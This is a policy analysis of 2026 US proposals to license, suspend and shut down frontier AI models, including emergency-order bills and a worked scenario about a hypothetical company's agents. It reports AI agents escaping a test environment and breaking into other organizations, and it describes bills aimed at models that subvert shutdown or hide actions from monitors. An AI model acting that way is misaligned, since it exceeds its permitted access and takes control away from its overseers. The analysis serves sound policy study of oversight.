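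### Was this licensing?

People with very different politics described the federal clearance system as licensing. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's post *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary licensing regime. In August, the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the administration's steps together created such a regime, although no single step did.

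A full license combines a ban, a test, conditions and a power of withdrawal. The government showed in June that it could withdraw a model when it removed Fable three days after release. The conditions it imposed were Anthropic's commitments and OpenAI's limited preview. Anthropic also had to convince officials that it had fixed the problem, which put the burden of proof on the company, as in most licensing plans.

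The ban is the weakest part of the comparison. Anthropic faced an 18-day ban that covered only foreign users, and OpenAI faced no publicly known ban. The Center for American Progress sees Anthropic's treatment as an implicit threat to every other developer. The timing makes this plausible, since OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 two weeks later against its wishes. But OpenAI might also have agreed to the delay because it wanted to keep the government's goodwill or took the risk seriously.

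It is therefore fair to describe those two releases as de facto licensing, in which companies need official consent although no law requires a license. The description may not fit every covered model since. Outsiders don't know whether any company has refused to take part in the framework, or what happened if one did.

The system also lacked most of the protections that a licensing law would normally give an applicant:

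| | June order and framework | Controls on Anthropic | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public criteria | No; the benchmark is classified and the framework unpublished | None | None |
| Deadline for a decision | None known; government access lasts up to 30 days | None | None announced |
| Reasons | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | No details in the letter; some given orally | No detailed reasons published |
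| Appeal | The order gives no enforceable rights | Very limited | No formal decision to appeal |

A lawsuit over the export controls would have been difficult because the 2018 law exempts most decisions made under it from the statute that normally lets courts review agency decisions. A company can still claim a violation of the Constitution.

A real license would also have protected Anthropic in June, because the company could at least have asked which condition it had broken. Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch, but this gave Anthropic no right to keep selling the model.

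There is a good argument for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and attackers could learn what to look for. That argument does not apply to deadlines, the form in which officials give reasons, or the name of the person who hears an appeal.

### Critics who want a law and critics who want less review

On the day it shut off its models, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a fair, clear and transparent process, and that this order had not followed such a process. At the end of June, it asked for rules that applied equally to all frontier developers.

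The Center for American Progress also wanted Congress to act. It accepted that the measures against Mythos might have been legitimate and that a president might need the power to restrict a model temporarily. But it wanted mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Otherwise, it warned, a president could make one political party a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the other, or delay a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested.

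These cases were hypothetical, but the suspicion of favoritism had some basis because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models. Some observers saw the June order as further punishment (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others thought Anthropic had invited the controls by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Gary Marcus, who in 2023 had wanted an agency with the power to recall AI products, said this recall made little sense, partly because it would encourage Chinese-born researchers to leave American companies.

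Opponents of regulation disliked the system too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that it looked likely to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. He was right about the burden for the companies affected in June, because Biden's order had required developers to report on their models but never to delay a release. Semafor also reported a fear in the industry that companies left out of the briefings knew too little about the review to volunteer for it.

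Abolishing the framework would not give Thierer's side what it wants, because the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic, not the framework, and would still have them. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued similarly in May that abandoning the draft order would leave officials to deal with companies through back channels and improvise in a crisis. The June controls support their fear of improvisation but weaken their case for the order, because Trump had signed it ten days earlier and it made no difference.

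Other critics thought the framework did too little. The AI Now Institute featured reporting that the leaked terms did not seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety. According to Fortune (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook known only to technology companies could not protect the public. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, preferred a federal system under civilian leadership. Her bill would license auditors, and bills that followed in the autumn would require permission for the models themselves.

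### From the framework to the accord

In September, a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Stan noted that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. Companies that had read the rules could plan a launch around them, while a new competitor would have to guess whether its model was covered. The White House had still not published the framework as of October 13, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

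By then the administration was talking about self-policing. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", the term he had chosen to replace "artificial intelligence". The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) described the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

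In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on the risks and opportunities within 120 days. One of its tasks is to consider how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

On December 3, members of the task force met the companies and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. None of these steps requires a company to get government consent before releasing a model, but the Commerce Department still has the export powers it used in June.

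## Bills for permits, charters and pre-release review in autumn 2026

While the White House was asking AI companies to regulate themselves, some members of Congress wanted to bar them from releasing powerful models without permission. In 2024 House Science Committee Democrats called the dangers SB 1047 addressed hypothetical. That view became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. More than 1,000 agents had traded tens of thousands of messages, and METR later found that about 700 joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered three organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta acknowledged a similar break-in, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario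 Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him.

The executives' appeals helped the sponsors of new bills argue their case, but they can't have inspired the first bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3. Amodei had also asked for outside evaluators inside the companies and coordination on the pace of progress, neither of which is a licensing requirement. The break-ins had a wider effect in Congress. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties cited them when urging House leaders to speed up AI oversight bills.

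### A ban, a pause and then approval

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled their bill on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence, with prison terms for violators, and pause development of other advanced AI. Once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, developers could resume work but would need its approval to release advanced models.

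The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence during September. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day they published it, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the proposed ban would have covered a model that had just gone on sale.

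The definition they announced with the bill was narrower. According to the press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system would have to exceed human abilities across "most domains", not just match them. The press release also left out the words about easy modification. A second part of the definition covers systems able to destroy or disempower humanity. In the first summary, this part included "undermining" the American government, which a lawyer could have argued covers a model that writes good propaganda, but the later wording mentions only overthrowing the government.

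The new definition still needs a list of domains and a choice of people to compare the system with. Suppose a model outperforms the average adult in 17 of 20 subjects but outperforms leading specialists in only 8. It would count as superintelligent if compared with the average adult, but would be legal if compared with the specialists.

Casar also drew attention to a ban on AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The weapons criterion is close to what the office Romney proposed would have tested for. The deception criterion is far too broad if read literally, because any chatbot can write a convincing lie for a novelist. The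 narrower "scheming" in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would be a better target.

The sponsors seem to have been undecided about what should happen to a model that can subvert shutdown commands. Their September 3 press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), included such systems among those nobody could develop. But it also said that the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and the summary gave subverting shutdown commands as an example. The difference matters to developers, who would much rather repair a model than lose it.

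### How long the pause might last

The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The European Union uses the same threshold to decide which models pose systemic risk, and ControlAI proposed it for training licenses. The imaginary company Larkspur could keep working on models the size of its first, which took 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but its 1.2 × 10²⁶ run would have to wait.

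The sponsors would end the pause once the department was running with rules and a review process. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a year to open, and Mark and Scher counted seven or eight months for the usual reviews and public comments on a major rule. At that speed, the pause would last at least 19 months. If efficiency kept tripling each year, a capability that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations at the start would take less than 10²⁵ by the end, so developers could reach it without breaking the pause. Efficiency might improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers could not test new methods on large models.

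The president would also have a lot of control over when the pause ended, because he would nominate the department's head and could dismiss them. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving the department half-staffed. Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", would be more likely to rush out weak rules. Sanders and Casar would give the department a board of expert advisers, who could object to weak rules but probably couldn't block them.

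After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get "final approval" before deploying it publicly, Roll Call reported. The second step is approval regulation. The first would be a training license if the department could reject a plan, and a notification requirement if it could not. The sponsors' summaries don't specify whether it could, and they give no passing score or deadline for either step.

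The first step is more relevant to the July break-in because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a permit needed only for public release would not have stopped them. The department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage, so it might have noticed weak isolation in a company's test environment if it had inspectors who knew what to look for.

### Charters for AI companies

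On October 1 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, published a framework for a National AI Charter Act. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States, under terms that combine bank regulation with the testing required for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). The charter would license the company, and the framework would also require approval of individual models.

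Under Rep. Pramila Jayapal's proposal for federal charters, Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve the rest. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that charters would need reapproval every ten years and that charter fees would fund the authority. A bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise the authority.

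Today an office in the Treasury Department, rather than Congress, approves national bank charters, using published requirements. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 for 20 years but refused to renew the charter in 1811, when the House rejected renewal by one vote and the vice president broke a tie against it in the Senate. The vote was partly about whether the country should have a national bank at all, a question largely separate from how safely this one was run.

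AI charters would probably become just as political. Legislators don't have to give reasons for their votes, so a rejected company would have trouble showing a court what the mistake was. If Congress used ordinary laws to approve charters, each would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A president who was angry with a company, as Trump was with Anthropic, could then keep it out of business. Congress would also become a very attractive target for lobbyists. AI companies and their supporters had already put hundreds of millions of dollars into the 2026 elections, according to Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*. (This Sanders is Nathan, a data scientist, and not the senator.)

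The $1 billion threshold is a poor measure of danger. Many young software companies reach that value without training a large model. A company that sells an AI assistant for lawyers might need a vote of Congress, while Larkspur, if investors valued it at $900 million, would take its frontier model to the authority instead. A company could also cross the threshold because investor sentiment shifted, without changing anything it does.

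Regulators granting a ten-year charter would know little about the models the company would build in the charter's later years. A company chartered in 2016, when most AI systems did one job, would have come up for renewal in 2026. The framework therefore depends on checks between renewals. High-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release, and officials and certified nonprofits could test them again once they were in use. Executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that their company was following the rules.

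Other terms would limit the power of large technology companies. A chartered company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and could not take part in search or social media. Amazon, which has its headquarters in Jayapal's district, rents out computing power and develops its own models, so it would have to choose between the two. Jayapal wants to stop cloud and chip companies from controlling the developers that depend on them. Separation might also help with safety, because an outside provider can check the size of training runs on the computers it rents to a developer.

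Boards would need a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. The proposal also covers copyright, surveillance data, pay and payments to the public. Jayapal wants all this in one law because, she says, lobbyists have been able to stall narrow bills one at a time. That may be true, but a law this broad would give companies from several industries a reason to oppose it together.

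Jayapal also wanted to prevent harms that the license Altman proposed in 2023 would not have covered. Her 2026 op-ed in The Capitol Forum, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate*, begins with a 19-year-old student who, by her account, died after ChatGPT gave him dangerous advice about drugs. His mother had testified at a hearing Jayapal hosted in September. Jayapal writes that companies could not deploy a model if it might escape its operators' control, contribute to weapons of mass destruction or make crime easier. Almost any useful model can make some crime easier, for example by translating a scammer's letters, so regulators would need a much narrower test.

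### Forty-five days with a safety board

A third bill would have created an AI Safety Board with access to new models for 45 days before release, compared with 30 days in Trump's June order and 90 days in the draft he refused to sign in May. At the pace of releases that spring, the board would have had about three models to examine at any time. Opponents blocked the bill in the Senate on September 29, the day Trump and six companies signed their accord.

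Officials have less power over a model if they can examine it but not refuse it. But early access, like Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program, might have shown them what a later licensing law should require.

### What had changed since 2023

| | Altman, May 2023 | Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Jayapal's framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Developing and releasing a model | Unclear, though companies would hold the licenses | Releasing a model, with plans submitted before development | Being an AI company, and releasing a high-risk system |
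| Which models or companies | Future models with dangerous capabilities | Models like GPT-4, and high-risk uses | Advanced models; the pause starts at 10²⁵ operations | Every AI company |
| What the applicant must show | That the model passes specific tests | That it has programs for testing, risk, data and incidents | That it follows rules still to be written and has no banned abilities | That it meets the charter's terms and its systems pass federal tests |
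| Who decides | A new agency | An independent body | A cabinet department | Congress or a new authority |

In 2023 Altman wanted to leave existing models alone and license more capable ones later. By 2026 those more capable models had arrived, and Sanders and Casar wanted to stop work on the next ones until the government was ready. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill. The engineer stressed that he was not speaking for his employer.

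A list of banned abilities requires a developer to prove that its model cannot do something, though it looks more precise than the 2023 proposals. Suppose testers make 1,000 varied attempts to get advice on building a weapon, and every attempt fails. They can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. If users then made a million similar attempts, as many as 3,000 might work. Regulators would have to decide how much remaining risk to accept, and none of the four proposals sets that standard.

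### Objections and the sponsors' answers

Critics of the superintelligence ban complain most about its definitions. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone could say which current practices a ban on self-improving AI would prohibit. Engineers already use AI agents to write training software, run experiments and pick the best results. The question arises from Casar's promise to halt AI that develops new AI "instead of humans". At a company where people choose the experiments and AI does most of the work, both sides could claim that the law supported them.

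Lorica says he is cautious about new regulation, but he supports compulsory security for training environments and outside access to unreleased models, and he thinks short delays to finish safety tests are a reasonable compromise. He is less sure who should decide that a model is safe, because government agencies will struggle to hire experts and companies shouldn't judge their own models. That difficulty applies equally to Jayapal's test facilities and the Department of Artificial Intelligence.

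A pause would also delay any benefits of the next models. Casar replied that the bill would not stop all AI, and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs. This is a fair answer for a small model that reads X-rays, but it is less convincing for a general-purpose model above the threshold that might help design drugs, because the developer could not start training it during the pause.

According to Casar, some people in the tech industry objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on a worldwide ban, and its sponsors would use export controls to slow other countries down. But the American pause would begin whether or not China agreed. Sanders could reply that building a dangerous system in America doesn't make it safer. That argument is good if the main danger is losing control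 of the system, but weaker if the danger is a rival's military.

The sponsors made a stronger case against relying on voluntary promises. Sanders' office pointed out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all pledged to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and said none had taken meaningful steps to honor the pledge. OpenAI paused some training later in September, after another of its models gained limited internet access, but the company could decide for itself when to resume. Casar said no other industry works this way.

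Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed Jayapal's framework. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* quotes Khan as saying that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have had to meet public terms for generations. Those industries have clearer boundaries than AI. Jayapal's framework doesn't define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast noted, so a bank with its own chatbot can't tell whether it would need a charter.

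### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to Landes. From January they will choose the committee chairs, so Ted Cruz will no longer control which AI bills get a hearing in the Senate Commerce Committee. Mike Johnson, who had opposed legislative restrictions on AI, will also lose the House speakership.

A licensing bill that gets a hearing would still need a lot of Republican support to become law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, could veto any that passed. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Neither the Sanders–Casar bill nor Jayapal's framework seems designed to attract Republicans. The FRONTIER Act, which would license auditors, does have sponsors from both parties.

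Voters may be more willing than their representatives to regulate AI. In an October survey cited by Schneier and Sanders, 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted stricter regulation. But the survey doesn't show that people want licenses, and exit polls found voters split over which party would better control the technology. Schneier and Sanders complained that the Democrats still had no compelling plan. Voters also passed about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures restricting data centers. They did so mainly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the votes are weak evidence of who they think should examine AI models.

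After the elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence, as Sanders and Casar had. Their bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, was in committee in both chambers. It will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027, so they would have to reintroduce it. Jayapal had not introduced her framework as a bill by November 28. Lorica doubted that such proposals would become law soon, but he thought some might become loyalty tests in the 2028 Democratic presidential primary.

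## Powers to suspend, revoke and punish

If Congress created a license for AI models, officials would sometimes have to revoke one, for example if an approved model turned out to be dangerous. The Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions, already has rules for this. Before an agency begins proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, it must tell the holder in writing what the problem is and allow a chance to fix it. The agency can skip both steps if the holder broke the rules willfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

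These rules would apply to an AI license unless Congress wrote different ones. They would also apply to a registration or charter, because the Act defines both as licenses. If a holder applies for renewal on time, the old license stays valid until the agency decides, so an agency can't close a company by ignoring its application. The billion-dollar companies in Jayapal's framework might not get that protection, because Congress would decide on their charters and the Act does not bind Congress.

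### How regulators stop a reactor or a drug

The NRC can make an order take effect immediately if it finds that safety requires it. On March 31, 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. No accident had occurred, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. A company that receives such an order can ask for a hearing. It can also ask for quick relief from the order's immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

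Removing a drug from the market usually takes much longer. The FDA must offer the maker a hearing before withdrawing an approval, and the maker can keep selling the drug in the meantime. In October 2020, the agency proposed withdrawing its approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, but it did not do so until April 2023.

The health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug is an "imminent hazard" to public health, and hold the hearing afterward. The secretary has to make this decision personally. In 1977 Secretary Joseph Califano used the power against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal buildup of acid in the blood. He still gave doctors about 90 days to move patients to other treatments.

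An AI regulator would need the power to issue both immediate and delayed shutdown orders. Officials would want to stop a model the same day if it were attacking power stations. But if thousands of clinics relied on a model with a subtle flaw, an immediate shutdown might do more harm than the flaw.

### Emergency powers in the AI proposals

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill backed its permits with emergency powers and civil and criminal penalties. Romney's S. 5616, introduced that December, focused on the release of models. Anyone who knowingly released a model that the under secretary had prohibited could go to prison for up to 10 years, and other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day. But the bill had no procedure for reopening a release decision if problems with the model emerged later.

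S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, would set a minimum fine of $1 million a day for avoiding its testing program, with no maximum. If the imaginary company Larkspur spent $120 million on a training run, it would owe at least that much in fines after 120 days. The bill would not let the Energy Department suspend a model, but the department would prepare options for Congress in case superintelligence seemed likely, which could include nationalization.

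Two House bills introduced on July 23, 2026, would let officials stop a model already in use. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, has the most detailed section on emergency orders of any proposal. Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident would have to involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

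The secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Normally the secretary would have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip the warning if the danger was too imminent. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To keep the model offline longer, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. That order would last 90 days, and the secretary would have to make a new finding for each renewal.

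The other bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), came from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran in the U.S. House. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, and suspend individual accounts. The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents would include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct that killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage would also count.

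Those incidents count only if they happen outside structured testing. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI said that the July attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation. A company in the same position could argue that its incident was exempt. Officials could reply that the exemption ended when the agents left the test environment, but the bill should state this.

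By September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third approach. It would let the government block the release of certain models and let a company challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

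Anthropic, which had switched off two models under the June 2026 export controls, drafted a bill that would require the government to go to court before blocking a model. Under the draft, which Baker Botts described in November, only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The department would have to point to a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

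According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a California report recommended letting state officials halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The shutdown order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Governor Newsom ordered the work that led to the report in September, two years after he vetoed SB 1047 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who had proposed a national registry of models in 2023.

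Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) also describes a power to limit how far companies use AI to design its own successors. California's legislature would have to approve all of these powers. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, it would override new state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Shutdown orders are not on that list, so this part of California's plan might survive.

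| Proposal | Who decides | What they must find | How long the order lasts | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616, December 2024 | Under secretary of commerce | Weapons or cyber risk that the developer has not dealt with, after a review | No end date | No special procedure; appeal to the commerce secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Review of final orders |
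| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Homeland security secretary | A covered incident has occurred | No end date | Appeal within 60 days of the order |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | The federal government | The model is unsafe | No text published | Company can sue |
| Anthropic's draft, autumn 2026 | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Draft not public | Approval before any halt |
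| California's plan, November 2026 | State officials | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Until the imminent danger passes | Review after the order |

### A released model attacks other companies

Suppose Larkspur has released the model it trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, keeps the weights on its own computers, and earned $600 million from the model last year. Customers use agents running on the model to maintain their software. One Monday, Larkspur discovers that these agents have broken into 30 other companies to get passwords that help them finish their tasks. The break-ins have cost $40 million so far. Nobody has been hurt, and nobody told the agents to break in.

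Under S. 5616, officials would probably be too late to prohibit Larkspur's model, because the under secretary could do so only after a review, and the 90-day review period ended months ago. Officials might argue that Larkspur releases the model again each time it gives a new customer access. The attorney general could also go to court if Larkspur had broken one of the bill's security standards, but neither route is suited to an ongoing attack.

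The Kill Switch Act fits the case much better because, although the damage is below $100 million, the agents are pursuing a goal that neither Larkspur nor its customers intended. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown that Monday after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Larkspur would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but would have to keep the model off while it waited. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. Larkspur could challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

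The answer would be less clear if a criminal customer had told the agents to attack. The operator would then have intended the goal, so a lawyer could argue that nobody had lost control of the model. Larkspur would still need the technical ability to suspend that customer's account, but the secretary might lack the legal basis for an emergency order.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to show that $40 million in damage pointed to a much bigger disaster. Evidence that the agents had reached a hospital network or a power company might be enough. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay about the bill, objects that developers would have to report any loss of control, but the government could act only on large events. The criticism is fair, but the secretary would not have to wait for the large event to happen.

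If the secretary issued a provisional order, Larkspur could apply for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have another 30 days to hold it and decide. If Larkspur applied on day 10, it might not get a decision until day 40, five days before the order expired. With a final order, Larkspur could lose up to 135 days before the secretary had to make a new finding. The secretary could also issue a narrower order that blocked the agents from the internet but let customers keep using the chatbot.

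Anthropic's draft would require a similar finding about the size of the danger, but Larkspur could keep the model running until a judge ruled. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing from the other side, so the delay could be short. But the department would need evidence it could show a judge that day. Most of that evidence would be on Larkspur's computers, and the company might be slow to hand it over if it feared a shutdown.

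For a case like this, California's trigger, a serious risk of losing control, seems better than the FRONTIER Act's because officials would not have to predict a billion-dollar loss. But the FRONTIER Act sets much better limits on an order once it is issued. A federal law could combine the two by letting officials order a short, fixed suspension based on the risk of losing control and requiring stronger evidence for a longer one.

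### Fines, prison and dissolution

Larkspur, with $600 million in annual revenue, takes in about $1.6 million a day. The maximum daily fine would be $1 million under S. 5616, $10 million under the FRONTIER Act's emergency section, and $20 million for disobeying an order under the Kill Switch Act. Before other costs, Larkspur would take in more each day than the S. 5616 fine, but the Kill Switch Act fine would be about 12 times its daily revenue. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue, or about $82 million a day, could afford even the largest of these fines for a while.

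Prison terms are harder than fines for a rich company to treat as a business expense. The FRONTIER Act has the same 10-year maximum as S. 5616, but only for people who willfully violate an emergency order or get someone else to do so. Sanders and Casar's summary sets a maximum of 20 years for anyone who tries to violate or get around their bans and pauses. They compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. With sentences this long, it is essential to define superintelligence clearly, because a researcher could otherwise go to prison for misjudging what a model would be able to do.

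Sanders and Casar would also impose a "corporate death penalty", presumably meaning that the government would dissolve the company. American companies are usually formed under state law, so a federal law would have to override state law or forbid the company to do business. Banking offers a precedent, because federal regulators can end the charter of a national bank convicted of money laundering. Dissolving an AI company also risks putting its model weights up for sale, because a dissolved company normally sells its property to pay its creditors and the weights might be the most valuable thing it owns. The law would have to exclude them from that sale.

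### Public and stolen weights

If Larkspur had published the model's weights, switching off the company's computers would stop only the copies running on them. At one byte per weight, the model's 500 billion weights take up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of chip memory on a server with eight H100 chips. Thousands of companies own or could rent such a server. Officials could still warn likely victims and ask websites to remove the files.

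Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would normally also cover altered versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs. This would prevent Larkspur from making a small change and releasing the model under another name. But the order would bind only Larkspur, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew about the order and acted with them, so a stranger who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

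The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through an API or a hosted service, so it would not cover a developer that only published weights. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) quotes Lieu as arguing that advanced models with private weights were already hacking companies. That is a good reason to deal with those models first. Officials could later widen the bill's definitions, but applying the shutdown requirement to published weights would in effect ban publishing them.

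When a model's weights are stolen, a suspension punishes the company that lost them and leaves the thief free to use them. If a foreign government stole a model that was good at finding security holes, taking the original away from American defenders could make things worse. The FRONTIER Act's partial orders would help, since the secretary could cut off the public and leave defenders with access.

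### The weights and customers left behind

After a shutdown, investigators need the weights to find out what went wrong and whether a repair works. The Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve them, along with records of what the model did. Sanders and Casar would have their new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Both rules make sense for the dangers they address, but destruction is hard to verify because copying a file leaves no visible trace. It would be reasonable to delete the working copies, keep one encrypted copy offline during the investigation, and then decide whether to destroy it.

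The FRONTIER Act lists storing a model among the possible sources of catastrophic risk, but its emergency orders cover only development, release and internal use. The commerce secretary could make better security a condition of using the model, but probably could not order a company to delete weights it was only storing. The 2024 model bill had a separate permit for possessing weights, so a company that lost that permit could not lawfully have kept them. Nuclear law goes further and lets the NRC take back the nuclear fuel of a company whose license it has revoked.

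Nuclear law also protects people who need the electricity. If the public needs a plant to keep running after its owner loses the license, the government can take it over, run it and compensate the owner. No AI proposal includes a similar power. The Kill Switch Act comes closest, because officials writing its rules would have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A company that received a shutdown order would also have to tell its users how the order might affect them.

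Suppose that 200 hospitals use Larkspur's model to summarize patient records. If regulators shut the model down, an earlier version might keep the hospitals' systems working, unless it has the same fault. Regulators could require a tested fallback as a condition of the original license, just as hospitals must have backup generators. Larkspur would have to pay to maintain an old model, but preparing in advance is much easier than finding a replacement on the day of a shutdown.

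### Guarding against political misuse

The export controls of June 2026 and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed why companies that accept the need for these powers might still fear them. Anthropic's draft offers the strongest protection, because an official with a grudge would have to convince a judge before acting. California would have a judge review the order afterward, require the least restrictive measure that removes the danger, and hold an inquiry after every shutdown.

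The Kill Switch Act limits officials mainly by allowing them to act only after an incident. That protects a company that has merely criticized the president, but an incident such as "concealment" is open to interpretation. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress and could order only measures proportionate to the incident. However, the secretary would also decide the company's request for reconsideration, and the bill sets no time limit on orders.

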